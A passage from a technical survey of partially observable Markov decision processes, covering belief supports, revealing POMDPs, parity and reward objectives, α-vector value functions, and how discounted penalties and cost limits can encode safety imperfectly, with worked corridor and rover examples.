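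For coBüchi objectives, the bound is 2^(6n) memory states. The example with six look-alike states also has a separate starting state, so n = 7 and the bound is 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion, although two memory states are enough.

A negative answer means only that no finite-state controller wins. The home-and-away example gets a negative answer, even though an agent that counts its rounds wins with probability 1. Restricting the agent to finite-state controllers doesn't make quantitative questions decidable, because these controllers can get arbitrarily close to the best probability of reaching a target.

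### Occasionally learning the true state

We can restrict how long the agent stays uncertain instead of restricting the policy. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent learns its exact state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that keeps resetting at random, where the agent observes each reset.

When the support is a single state, it determines the belief, because that state has probability 1. Under a policy based on supports, the situation is therefore the same every time a particular state is revealed. If there is some chance of visiting a good state afterwards, there is the same chance next time. Over infinitely many repetitions, the good state is visited infinitely often with probability 1. This rules out the mistake in the example with A and B, where the chance of being in A shrank towards zero and was never restored.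 The belief-support MDP is therefore sound for all parity objectives in weakly revealing POMDPs.

It is also complete if the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, which covers both Büchi and coBüchi objectives. If the agent keeps learning that it is in a particular state, and can avoid priority 1 with certainty from there, the supports are enough to find a policy that does so. If it can't, every policy has at least some fixed positive risk of visiting priority 1 each time the agent learns it is in that state, because a safety objective with value 1 always has a policy that attains it. Priority 1 then recurs forever, so a winning policy must also visit priority 2 infinitely often, and the supports are enough to find such a policy too. For these priorities, deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete.

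The argument fails for priorities 1, 2 and 3. The home-and-away example is weakly revealing because the agent recognises home and returns there infinitely often. But between two visits, it has to reach success while avoiding error. This reachability problem has value 1, but no policy attains that value, so the risk can shrink from round to round but is never zero.

Belly and colleagues use this to prove undecidability. They replace the unready and ready states with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton, and each of its steps has an even chance of sending the process home. Acting leads to success if the automaton is in an accepting state and to error otherwise. If the automaton has value 1, the agent can use words with acceptance probabilities closer and closer to 1 in successive rounds and err only finitely often. If it doesn't, the probability of error each time the agent acts is at least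 some fixed positive number, so an agent that keeps acting errs infinitely often. A winning policy therefore exists exactly when the automaton has value 1, which no algorithm can decide.

An agent that learns its state infinitely often can also take a very long time to learn it first. One family of weakly revealing POMDPs works like a binary counter. Only one sequence of signals counts down to zero without repeating a step, and a wrong signal can reset the counter. In the 22-state version, the agent needs more than a million steps before it has any chance of learning its state. Checking whether a POMDP is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete.

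### A chance of learning the state at every step

Belly and colleagues use the term "strongly revealing" for the revealing POMDPs introduced earlier, in which every transition may show the agent its new state. An algorithm can check this condition in polynomial time by looking at each transition.

The home-and-away example doesn't meet this condition, because no signal shows that the process has become ready. If every move had even a 1% chance of revealing the new state, the agent could wait until it saw "ready", as with the device's status light. Finite memory would then be enough. In strongly revealing POMDPs, the belief-support MDP gives the right answer for every parity objective, and deciding whether a policy wins almost surely is EXPTIME-complete.

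*Revealing POMDPs* extends this to quantitative questions. The value, which is the best probability of meeting a parity objective, equals the best probability that the agent learns it is in a state from which it can win almost surely. An algorithm can therefore approximate the value in exponential time. Some policy attains the value, so if the value is 1, some policy wins with probability 1. These results apply when the agent faces only chance. With an opponent, almost-sure coBüchi remains undecidable even when every transition may reveal the state.

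The strongly revealing case also gives a one-sided test for all other POMDPs. An engineer can add a small chance of revealing the state to every transition and then solve the modified problem. If no policy wins almost surely with this extra information, none does without it. Belly and colleagues suggest first solving the fully observed MDP, which takes only polynomial time, and moving to the revealing version if the MDP has a winning policy. The second test can rule out more cases. For example, suppose the agent gets only one attempt and must choose a different action in each of two states. It wins almost surely if it always sees the state, but not if it sees the state only sometimes. If both tests find a winning policy, the original POMDP may or may not have one.

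Parity questions also become easier if the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of several transition functions applies. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) shows that an algorithm can then decide whether the value is 1. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) translates POMDPs into this form if the agent never loses track of the state once it knows it, and if its observations determine whether it has won. The translation preserves the value but can make the model exponentially larger. This translation is relevant to posterior-deterministic POMDPs, for which Fijalkow and colleagues leave the extension from reachability to ω-regular objectives as future work.

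### The revealing Tiger experiment

Belly and colleagues tested their algorithm on a strongly revealing version of the Tiger problem. Each time the agent listens, it gets a correct hint with probability 0.80, a wrong hint with probability 0.15 and a conclusive signal of the tiger's position with probability 0.05. An agent can win with probability 1 by listening until it gets the conclusive signal, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then opening the safe door.

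This policy ignores the ordinary hints, because each one leaves both positions in the support. An agent that tracked its belief could open a door once one side was three hints ahead. It would need only about five attempts and would be right about 99.3% of the time, but not with probability 1.

Belly and colleagues compared the policy from the belief-support MDP with three deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO. These agents received the current support as input and trained for 10,000 steps with default settings. They earned 100 points for a good event and lost 1 for a bad one. Belly and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 500 steps and measured how long each agent went without a good event to make up for an earlier bad one. None of the three methods matched the belief-support policy, and moderate tuning of the rewards and settings didn't change this.

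The experiment is weak evidence about deep reinforcement learning in general. The learning agents had only three decisions to get right, one for each support that occurs before a door is open, but they may have had very few chances to learn how useful the certain signal was. An agent that picks actions at random gets that signal before opening a door in only about one attempt in 41, and 10,000 training steps amount to only 20 test-length runs. The algorithm had a complete model of the problem and didn't need to explore.

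## Adding up reward over beliefs

Safety, reachability and parity objectives classify each run as good or bad, but many tasks need a finer scale. For example, a delivery robot may gain reward for each parcel and lose reward for each collision, with the goal of maximizing its total. The best action can then depend on how likely each state is, which the belief support does not record.

### One support, two best actions

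In the corridor with a sensor, suppose that playing R in cell 2 pays 1, each fall costs C, and everything else pays 0. The robot starts in cell 3. After n moves L, each followed by "interior", it is still in cell 3 with probability p = 1/(1 + 9n). If only the next step counts, L is worth 0 and R is worth

(1 − p) − 0.9 · C · p

so R is better when p < 1/(1 + 0.9C), which is the same as n > C/10. With C = 10, the two actions tie after one reading of "interior", and R is better from the second reading on. The support is {2,3} the whole time.

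The best action changes again when the robot plans further ahead. The table gives it for C = 10 with one, two or three steps left.

| Readings of "interior" | Probability of cell 3 | R's worth in one step | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | tie | L | L |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.47 | R | R | L |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.64 | R | R | L |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.89 | R | R | tie |
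| 11 | 0.010 | 0.90 | R | R | R |

With three steps left, the robot has time to use L to learn its position, a benefit that a one-step comparison leaves out. L will probably take it to cell 1, where the reading "edge" identifies its position exactly. One R then brings it back to cell 2, and another R earns the reward with no risk of a fall. Playing R immediately is better only after more than ten readings in a row, and the probability of even ten is only about one in 100 million.

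### What the supports no longer provide

The algorithms for certain safety worked through a finite list of supports. Here every belief in the sequence 1/(1 + 9n) has its own value, so the relevant state space is infinite.

Those algorithms also did not need exact probabilities. If the motors work with probability s, R becomes better in the one-step comparison when n > C(1 − s). For C = 10, this happens from the second reading if s is 0.9 and from the third if s is 0.8. An engineer who mistakes one value for the other now gets the wrong policy, even with a correct table of supports. Raising C only postpones the switch to R, which matters if the cost is meant to enforce safety.

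Closure under subsets also no longer holds when reward is added up over beliefs. Under the safety objective, a policy that was safe from {2,3} was also safe from {3}. With rewards, a robot that plays R after two readings has an expected gain of 0.47, but playing R from {3} has an expected loss of 9.

A support therefore no longer has a single set of allowed actions. A shield could store "L only" for {2,3}, and that entry would always be correct. A list of the best actions would need an entry for each range of beliefs, and those ranges change with the number of steps left.

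### Values built from straight lines

For a fixed number of steps, the values still have a finite description. Consider a plan that fixes the first action and what to do after each possible observation. It has some expected reward α(s) from each state s, and from a belief b it earns the average of these numbers, weighted by b. The agent picks the best plan for its belief, so

V(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) · α(s)

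Each plan gives a linear function, usually called an α-vector. Smallwood and Sondik proved that the maximum of these functions is convex and consists of finitely many flat pieces.

With one step left at {2,3}, the corridor has two α-vectors. Listing the reward from cell 2 first and from cell 3 second, they are (0, 0) for L and (1, −9) for R. With three steps left, three plans matter:

- Play R at once, then L, then R if the reading is "interior". This gives (1.01, −9).
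- Play L first, then R whatever the reading, and R again if the reading was "edge". This gives (0.91, 0).
- Play L first. After "edge", play R twice. After "interior", play L once more before trying R. This gives (0.82, 0.09).

The value is the largest of 1.01 − 10.01p, 0.91 − 0.91p and 0.82 − 0.73p, where p is the probability of cell 3. The first plan is best when p is below 1/91, the second when p is between 1/91 and 1/2, and the third when p is above 1/2.

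Convexity partly replaces closure under subsets, because it implies that being given more information never lowers the expected reward on average. For example, after two readings, the best single step has an expected reward of 0.47. If someone first told the robot which cell it was in, it would play R in cell 2 and L in cell 3, and its expected reward would be 0.95.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that an algorithm computes the vectors for n steps from those for n − 1 by combining each action with every way of assigning one of the old vectors to each observation. The corridor has two actions and three observations ("edge", "interior" and a fall), so the algorithm generates 2 vectors for one step, 2 · 2³ = 16 for two steps, 8,192 for three and about 10¹² for four. Most of these vectors are not the best at any belief, and practical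 algorithms prune them after each round. Pruning does not always make the computation feasible, because the value function itself may have exponentially many pieces.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given reward within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model. An algorithm can search the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. If the agent observes nothing, a policy is just a list of actions, and the problem is NP-complete. With full observation, it can be solved in polynomial time.

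The same paper shows that an agent with only polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely can't follow an optimal policy in every POMDP, even after unlimited computation in advance.

### Discounted reward

If the discount factor γ is below 1 and each reward is between 0 and 1, everything after the first n steps adds at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the total. To keep this below 0.01, an algorithm has to look 149 steps ahead at γ = 0.95 and about 11,500 steps ahead at γ = 0.999. Looking a finite number of steps ahead is therefore enough to approximate the discounted value in every POMDP, whatever its observations.

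The infinite-horizon value is still convex, but it may have infinitely many pieces. *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon* (Sawaki and Ichikawa, 1978) shows that finitely many pieces are enough to approximate it to within any tolerance. The matching near-optimal policies take one fixed action on each piece.

There are too many plans over 149 steps to list, so practical methods update the value only at selected beliefs. Each update produces one α-vector, which belongs to a real plan and so gives a valid lower bound at every belief. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Ho and colleagues adapted for reachability, adds an upper bound and explores the beliefs where the two bounds are furthest apart.

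HSVI relies on discounting to terminate. For an overall tolerance ε, it accepts a gap of ε/γᵗ between the bounds at depth t, because an error at that depth has a smaller effect on the value at the start. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the accepted gap passes 20 at depth 149. No discounted total can exceed 20, so the search never has to go deeper. At γ = 1 the accepted gap is 0.01 at every depth, and Ho and colleagues show a small example in which the search never ends.

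Convexity can also guide methods that learn from experience. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses it as extra information in deep reinforcement learning on beliefs.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) restates the known result that it is undecidable whether some policy reaches a given discounted reward. As with the probability of staying safe, the difficulty comes from exact ties with the target reward. The question becomes NP-complete if the agent's policy can depend only on the latest observation. For such policies, even approximating the best reward in polynomial time is possible only if P = NP.

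The same split between estimates and exact answers appears when the objective accounts for risk. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) considers four risk measures, including CVaR, which averages the reward over only the worst outcomes. The discounted value can be approximated for all four. But for every rational discount factor, it is undecidable whether the CVaR of the discounted reward in a robust POMDP exceeds a given threshold.

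### Total reward without a discount

Without discounting, the total reward may be infinite. The safe cyclic policy in the corridor earns 1 about every 4.2 steps forever. Its total is infinite, but so is that of a robot that earns 1 every million steps forever, so the criterion ranks the two equally. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) allows infinity as a value. It defines the value of a belief as the limit of the n-step values, each of which is piecewise linear and convex.

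Total reward is no easier to approximate when it is finite, because reachability is a special case. Ho and colleagues add one absorbing state and one action that leads there from any target state with reward 1. All other rewards are 0. A run then has total reward 1 if the agent reaches the target and uses the action, and 0 otherwise, so the best expected total equals the best probability of reaching the target. An algorithm that could approximate total reward in every POMDP could therefore approximate reachability, which is impossible.

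When γ = 1, the n-step values still rise to the limit, as they do for reachability, but the bound γⁿ/(1 − γ) from the discounted case, which limits how far they are below it, has no counterpart.

Very long runs are easier to control in problems where every step has a positive cost. If each step costs at least 1 and the agent has to minimise its expected cost of reaching a goal, a policy with expected cost 50 takes at most 50 steps on average. By Markov's inequality, it has less than a 1% chance of needing more than 5,000 steps. Horák and colleagues developed a version of HSVI for such problems, with convergence guarantees. Ho and colleagues point out that it does not extend to reachability, where waiting adds no cost and the goal may be unreachable from some states.

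### Paying an agent for what it knows

So far the rewards depend on the state and the action. A surveillance system's task may instead be simply to know where something is. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of finding a hidden object. An agent can locate the object without ever seeing it, by ruling out every other place. A reward for seeing the object would miss this case, and fixing that would require storing the whole history in the state.

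They let the reward ρ(b, a) depend on the belief itself and call the result a ρPOMDP. One natural choice is the negative entropy

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of states. For two states, it is 1 when the agent is certain and 0 when both states are equally likely. Their main theorem is that a convex ρ gives convex values at every horizon. Taking expectations, sums and maxima preserves convexity, so the proof for ordinary rewards carries over.

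If ρ also consists of finitely many linear pieces, the only change the usual algorithms need is to include one of the reward's vectors in each new plan. For example, suppose the agent may guess the state at every step and earns 1 for a correct guess. The expected reward of its best guess is the largest probability in the belief, which is a maximum of linear functions. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues (2018) note in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* that piecewise-linear convex rewards can express the same problems as a framework with ordinary linear rewards for information.

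Negative entropy is convex and curved, so an algorithm has to approximate it with tangents, which lie below it. An error of at most e in each step's reward changes the discounted value by at most e/(1 − γ). Entropy's slope grows without bound near certainty, but Araya-López and colleagues prove that a dense enough set of tangents still makes the error arbitrarily small. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) restricts its rewards to piecewise-linear ones, on the grounds that offline planners would have to approximate other rewards anyway.

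### When information lowers the reward

Some reasonable tasks have rewards that are not convex in the belief. Fehr and colleagues describe a museum whose monitoring system earns a reward for each visitor it has located with enough certainty. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) writes this as a reward of 1 whenever the largest probability in the belief exceeds a threshold.

With two rooms, a threshold of 0.9 and a belief of 0.95 in the first room, the system earns a reward of 1. It could also check a camera that makes it certain of the first room with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it with even odds. Its average belief would stay at 0.95, as it must, but its expected reward would fall to 0.9, so it does better by not checking.

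Privacy objectives show the same effect more strongly. A system that should serve people without learning who they are, or a vehicle that should hide its position from an observer, receives the most reward when the belief is spread out. These rewards are typically concave, so tangents from below cannot approximate them.

Fehr and colleagues replace convexity with a weaker property, Lipschitz continuity. A function on beliefs is Lipschitz continuous if its values at any two beliefs differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Given this constant, each computed value bounds the values of all nearby beliefs, so HSVI can work with cones instead of planes. Every ordinary reward is Lipschitz because it is linear in the belief. The museum's reward is not, because it jumps at the threshold, but it would be if a steep smooth curve replaced the jump.

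They prove that a Lipschitz reward gives Lipschitz values at any finite horizon, but their constant can grow by a factor of 2γ per step. For γ = 0.95 and 149 steps, that is a factor of about 10⁴¹, which is too large for an algorithm to use. For infinite horizons, the result covers only discount factors below 0.5. They also tried guessing a small constant and doubling it whenever the search failed, but this loses the guarantee.

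Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, removes the restriction for every discount factor below 1. When an algorithm averages over observations, it multiplies the value of the next belief by the probability of the observation. The earlier proof bounded these two factors separately, which made its constant large. But Bayes' rule divides by the same probability to compute the next belief. Molloy extends the value function to beliefs whose weights do not add up to 1, so that doubling all the weights doubles the value. The multiplication and division then cancel, and the constant is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the extended reward, or 20 times at γ = 0.95.

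Molloy's test used a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around. The agent sees only whether its cell is black or white, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. One reward function rewards certainty about the agent's column and the other rewards uncertainty, with γ = 0.95. Over 100 runs of 100 steps, the agent rewarded for certainty had the right column as its best guess in 98.8 steps per run on average. The agent rewarded for uncertainty was right in 37.2 steps, close to the 33 expected from pure guessing, and an agent that moved at random was right in 83.8. Random movement therefore usually reveals the column here, so an agent has to choose its moves to stay uncertain.

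The bounds tightened for both rewards during the search, but Molloy has not yet proved that the bounds always stay valid or that they converge. Monte Carlo planning works with any reward on beliefs, even a discontinuous one, but it has no firm bound on the error after a given amount of computation.

### Long-run average reward

For a system that runs indefinitely, engineers often care about the long-run average reward per step. The rewards in any finite stretch of a run don't affect this average. In the corridor, the one-time penalty C for a fall therefore makes no difference. A fall matters because every later step in the pit earns zero reward.

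This changes the best policy. A robot that keeps taking the same small risk at {2,3} eventually falls and averages 0. It might survive if the risks shrink fast enough, but that requires ever longer series of "interior" readings, which are too rare to raise the average. The robot does best by playing R at {1} and {2} and L at {2,3}. Each cycle earns 1 and takes 4.2 steps on average, so the long-run average is about 0.237. Here the supports are enough to choose the actions, although the long-run average depends on the exact probabilities.

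In general they are not enough. If a target state is absorbing and gives reward 1 at every step, and all other states give 0, the expected long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching the target. Therefore, no algorithm can approximate this average for every POMDP. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves this even for agents that observe nothing.

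Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that the discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, tends to the long-run average value as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Each discounted value can be approximated, but the long-run average value cannot, because no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, how close to 1 γ must be for a good approximation.

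An expected average can also hide large differences between runs. An expectation of 1/2 may mean that every run averages 1/2, or that half of them average 1 and the rest 0. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, therefore ask whether an agent can make the average of its own run meet a threshold with probability 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Required average | Finite-state controllers | Unlimited memory |
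|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| above a threshold below 1 | undecidable | undecidable |

An average of exactly 1 still allows infinitely many bad steps if they become rare. For example, a run that earns 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 1 at all others, has average 1. Under a finite-state controller, however, any step that keeps recurring does so with a fixed positive frequency, so an average of 1 means that the bad steps eventually stop, which is a coBüchi objective.

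In the example with six look-alike states, if every state except Y and Y′ gives a reward of 1, alternating a and b averages 1, while every policy based on the support averages less. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that if any finite-state controller succeeds, then one with at most 2^(3n + m) memory states also succeeds, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For the six states and their starting state, this bound is 2²³, or about 8.4 million, compared with the earlier coBüchi bound of 4.4 trillion.

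With unlimited memory, the agent can make its errors rarer and rarer, and the undecidability proof again starts from the question of whether a probabilistic automaton has value 1. For thresholds below 1, the proof starts from the question of whether some word has an acceptance probability above a given number. An agent that repeats one word forever turns this probability into a frequency that almost every run attains. This doesn't require unlimited memory, so the problem remains undecidable even when the agent is restricted to finite-state controllers.

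### End components in revealing POMDPs

Asadi and colleagues prove that approximating the expected long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete in revealing POMDPs. Their algorithm again uses belief supports, but they play a smaller role than they did for safety. The algorithm uses them to find where the agent can settle, then computes the value of settling there separately.

The agent can settle in a support end component, keeping its belief support among the component's supports indefinitely. In a revealing POMDP, any state in one of these supports may also be revealed without the agent leaving the component. Asadi and colleagues use this to show that the best long-run average reward in a maximal component doesn't depend on the starting belief.

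The proof compares two agents that start in the same component with different beliefs. The first follows a good policy until it learns its state. The second waits until it learns its own state, then steers towards the state the first agent found. This takes at most n − 1 moves if each move leads where intended, and the agent can try again if one doesn't. From there it copies the first agent's policy, and the time lost at the beginning doesn't affect its long-run average reward. The argument also bounds how quickly averages over finitely many steps approach the limit, so an algorithm can determine when it has looked far enough ahead.

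The agent still has to choose a component and reach it, possibly without being sure of arriving. Asadi and colleagues turn this into a reachability problem. Whenever the agent learns its state, it may commit to a component. If the best long-run average it can get from that state inside the component is 0.7, committing leads to a target with probability 0.7 and to a dead end otherwise. The best probability of reaching the target in this new POMDP equals the best long-run average in the original. The new POMDP is also revealing, so the exponential-time approximation algorithm for reachability applies.

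The corridor becomes revealing if its sensor sometimes shows the exact cell. If each reading is exact with probability 0.1, the robot can occasionally play R again without going back to cell 1, and its best average rises from 0.237 to 0.251. The best average is 0.328 at probability 0.5, and 0.5 when every reading is exact. Asadi and colleagues propose using such differences to decide whether a better sensor is worth buying. Going from probability 0.1 to 0.5 raises the average by 0.076, so the upgrade is worth buying if it costs less than that per step.

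The matching lower bound is proved by a reduction from certain safety, the problem of deciding whether an agent can avoid bad states with certainty. Starting from any POMDP with bad states, Asadi and colleagues make the bad states absorbing and give a reward of 1 at every step outside them. They then add a chance that each move reveals the new state and a chance that it sends the process back to the start. An agent that can stay safe with certainty averages 1. Any other agent has at least a fixed risk of reaching a bad state after each restart, so it eventually reaches one with probability 1 and averages 0. Any estimate with an error below 1/2 distinguishes the two cases, so even a very rough approximation of the long-run average is as hard as deciding certain safety.

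## Writing safety as a penalty or a cost limit

Most planning and learning software maximises a discounted reward, so a common way to make an agent safe is to give accidents a large negative reward. Another is to keep the reward unchanged and limit the expected cost or the probability of an accident. Both methods rely on exact beliefs and can permit accidents that the engineer meant to exclude.

### The standard encoding

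The simplest encoding gives a reward of −1 the first time a run enters a bad state and then moves the run to a sink, where every reward is 0. All safe steps also earn 0. A safe run therefore has total reward 0 and an unsafe run has total reward −1, so for every policy

P(safe) = 1 + E[total reward]

This equation holds only without discounting. With a discount factor γ, the penalty for an accident at step t is γᵗ. At γ = 0.95, a policy that is certain to have an accident at step 100 has an expected penalty of about 0.006, while a policy with an immediate 1% risk and no risk afterward has an expected penalty of 0.01. The discounted reward is therefore higher for the policy that is certain to fail than for the one that stays safe with probability 99%.

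At this discount factor, the same reversal happens for any accident that is certain to happen at step 90 or later. Raising γ to 0.99 moves this threshold to step 459, and raising it to 0.999 moves it to step 4,603. The ranking is wrong for a robot that has to work indefinitely, but it would be correct if each step ended the run with probability 1 − γ, since most runs would then be over before the accident.

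### Why no discounted reward is exact

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward can encode reachability exactly for all transition probabilities, even if the agent sees the state and the reward depends on the whole history. Their proof is for reaching a target, but they note that it can be adapted to safety.

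Suppose an agent in a safe state can stay or leave. Staying always keeps it safe, and leaving always leads to a bad state, so a correct reward must rank staying above leaving by some margin. Now suppose that, one time in a million, staying leads to the bad state and leaving leads to a permanently safe one. An agent that always stays will eventually reach the bad state with probability 1, so leaving gives the better chance of being safe forever. But the new transitions almost never occur in the early steps that dominate the discounted sum, so the discounted rewards of the two policies hardly change, and staying still has the higher one if the new probabilities are small enough.

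An engineer might well prefer that the agent stay, since it would then survive a million steps on average. In this example, being safe forever is arguably a less sensible objective than the discounted reward.

Alur and colleagues use a similar example to show that safety is not robust. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can make the best policy for the estimated model fail with certainty in the real one. They also prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal safety with a bound on the number of mistakes that does not depend on the transition probabilities.

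The theorem assumes the designer chooses the reward and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities, as in reinforcement learning. It does not apply to the expected long-run average reward, which equals the probability of safety when each step earns 1 until the first accident and 0 afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes a learning method by Le and colleagues that maximises a long-run average by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. The method eventually converges but gives no guarantee after any finite number of samples.

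### Choosing the discount factor before the policy

For any fixed policy, the discounted score 1 + E[discounted reward] tends to the probability of safety as γ approaches 1. Chakraborty and colleagues use this limit to justify running a discounted planner inside CPLUS, but they go too far in claiming that for any threshold α and tolerance ε, there is a discount factor for which every policy with a score above α is safe with probability above α − ε.

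No discount factor has this property in the corridor with a sensor. Suppose γ = 0.999 and the robot follows its safe policy for 10,000 moves, then drives into the pit. Its score is about 0.99995, but its probability of staying safe is 0. With a higher γ, the robot can get the same score by waiting longer before it drives into the pit.

The claim is true if we choose the discount factor after the policy. A single discount factor also works for any finite set of policies, such as all deterministic controllers with at most ten memory states. The second half of the proposition, that a safe policy has a high score, holds for every discount factor because discounting can only shrink the penalty.

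The best discounted score does tend to the best probability of safety. Let Uₙ again be the best probability of staying safe for n steps. Every accident within n steps costs at least γⁿ, so no policy can score more than

1 − γⁿ · (1 − Uₙ)

As γ approaches 1, this bound approaches Uₙ, which tends to the best probability of safety as n grows. A planner can therefore estimate that probability from the best score. But approximate planners usually find only policies with nearly the best score, and these may be unsafe.

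The controllers that CPLUS returns are unaffected because Storm checks them separately. But CPLUS is guaranteed to find a controller only if the planner's policy exceeds the threshold in actual safety, not just in discounted score.

### Finite penalties

When an agent also earns rewards for its task, the size of the penalty determines how much accident risk it accepts for reward. In the corridor where R earns a reward of 1 in cell 2 and a fall carries a penalty of C, a robot that looks one step ahead plays R when its probability of being in cell 3 is below 1/(1 + 0.9C). This threshold is positive for every finite C. At the threshold, the risk of falling is about 1/C, so with C = 1,000 the robot accepts a risk of nearly 0.1% for a reward of 1.

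In the corridor, this rarely matters. With C = 1,000, the robot needs 101 readings of "interior" in a row before it plays R, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸. In other tasks, small risks are frequent. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of an accident, which reduces total reward by 1,000, including lost future rewards. Each delivery is worth 0.9 on average, so the agent keeps making them. The probability of an accident within 10,000 deliveries is 63%.

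An infinite penalty would remove this trade-off. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) shows that, without discounting, a policy that minimises expected cost also minimises the probability of failure as the cost of failure tends to infinity. But the agent would then give up any amount of reward to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of failure.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) increases the penalty when the agent is unsure of its state. It replaces the expected cost at each step with CVaR, the average cost over the worst part of the belief. If the corridor robot uses the worst 5% of its belief and C = 10, it first plays R after 21 readings instead of two. Existing planners only need to change how they calculate the cost, but the penalty is still finite, so a small enough risk is worth taking.

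### Limits on cost and on failure

In a constrained POMDP, the agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on its expected total cost. In a chance-constrained POMDP, the limit applies to the probability of entering a bad state. This is a special case of a cost limit in which the first entry into a bad state has cost 1, everything else has cost 0 and there is no discounting.

For other costs, the two kinds of limit can differ greatly. A limit of 1 on expected damage allows either damage of 1 in every run or a 1% chance of damage of 100. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, therefore maximise the expected payoff while requiring a minimum payoff with a given probability. They compare a policy that earns 10,000 with probability 1% with one that earns 100 with probability 99%.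 The first has the higher expected payoff, 100 against 99, but a requirement to earn at least 100 with probability 90% rules it out.

Discounting the costs distorts a limit in the same way it distorts a penalty. With γ = 0.95, a limit of 0.01 permits a policy that is certain to cause an accident at step 100.

The best policy under a limit may also have to choose actions at random. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 and fails with probability 10%, a safe action gives 0, and the failure limit is 5%. A deterministic policy must choose the safe action and gets no reward. A policy that picks each action half the time gets an average reward of 0.5 and meets the limit, although half the time it takes an action whose failure probability is twice the limit.

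The usual way to solve a constrained problem turns the limit back into a penalty. The algorithm maximises

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d)

where d is the limit. It raises the multiplier λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that doesn't know the model and remembers only its last l actions and observations. It gives the first bounds on both the lost reward and the excess cost after a finite amount of learning.

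One of the two assumptions behind the bounds is that some policy has a cost below the limit by a positive margin, which prevents λ from growing indefinitely. Costs are never negative, so a limit of zero leaves no margin. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that must avoid accidents with certainty.

The other assumption is that old information fades. When two histories continue with the same action and observation, the distance between their beliefs must fall to at most a fixed fraction, 1 − κ, of its previous value. The corridor with a sensor violates this assumption. Its beliefs after n and n + 1 readings of "interior" get closer as n grows, but the ratio of each gap to the previous one tends to 1.

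When the assumption holds, forgetting older information changes each policy's value by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)². For κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, this bound falls below 0.01 at l = 17. With two actions and three observations, the agent would then have to distinguish more than 10¹³ recent histories.

### Two tunnels and one budget

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all runs, so an agent can exceed the limit in one situation if it stays below it in another. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover that can cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks incurs a cost of 10 in wheel damage, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Crossing A has an expected cost of 8 if the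 sensor reads "rocky" and 2 if it reads "clear".

In a simplified version, the rover decides at the start whether to approach A or take B. Two plans meet the limit:

- Approach A and cross it whatever the sensor reads. The expected cost is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, and the expected reward is 12.
- Take B from the start. The expected cost is also 5, and the expected reward is 10.

The first plan is optimal. It sends the rover into A after a reading of "rocky", even though the expected cost is then 8 and a lower-cost action is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

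Replanning doesn't solve the problem. If the rover reads "rocky" and plans again with the same limit of 5, it turns away from A and gives up the reward that made it choose A at the start. Replanning earned an average reward of only 6.12 in simulations, while taking B would have earned 10.

Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards and picks the best action for each belief separately. This fails here because the right action after "rocky" depends on the plan for "clear", even though that plan doesn't change the belief after "rocky". If the rover plans to spend 2 after "clear", it can cross A after "rocky", which spends 8. If it plans to spend 4 after "clear", crossing A after "rocky" would raise the average to 6 and break the limit.

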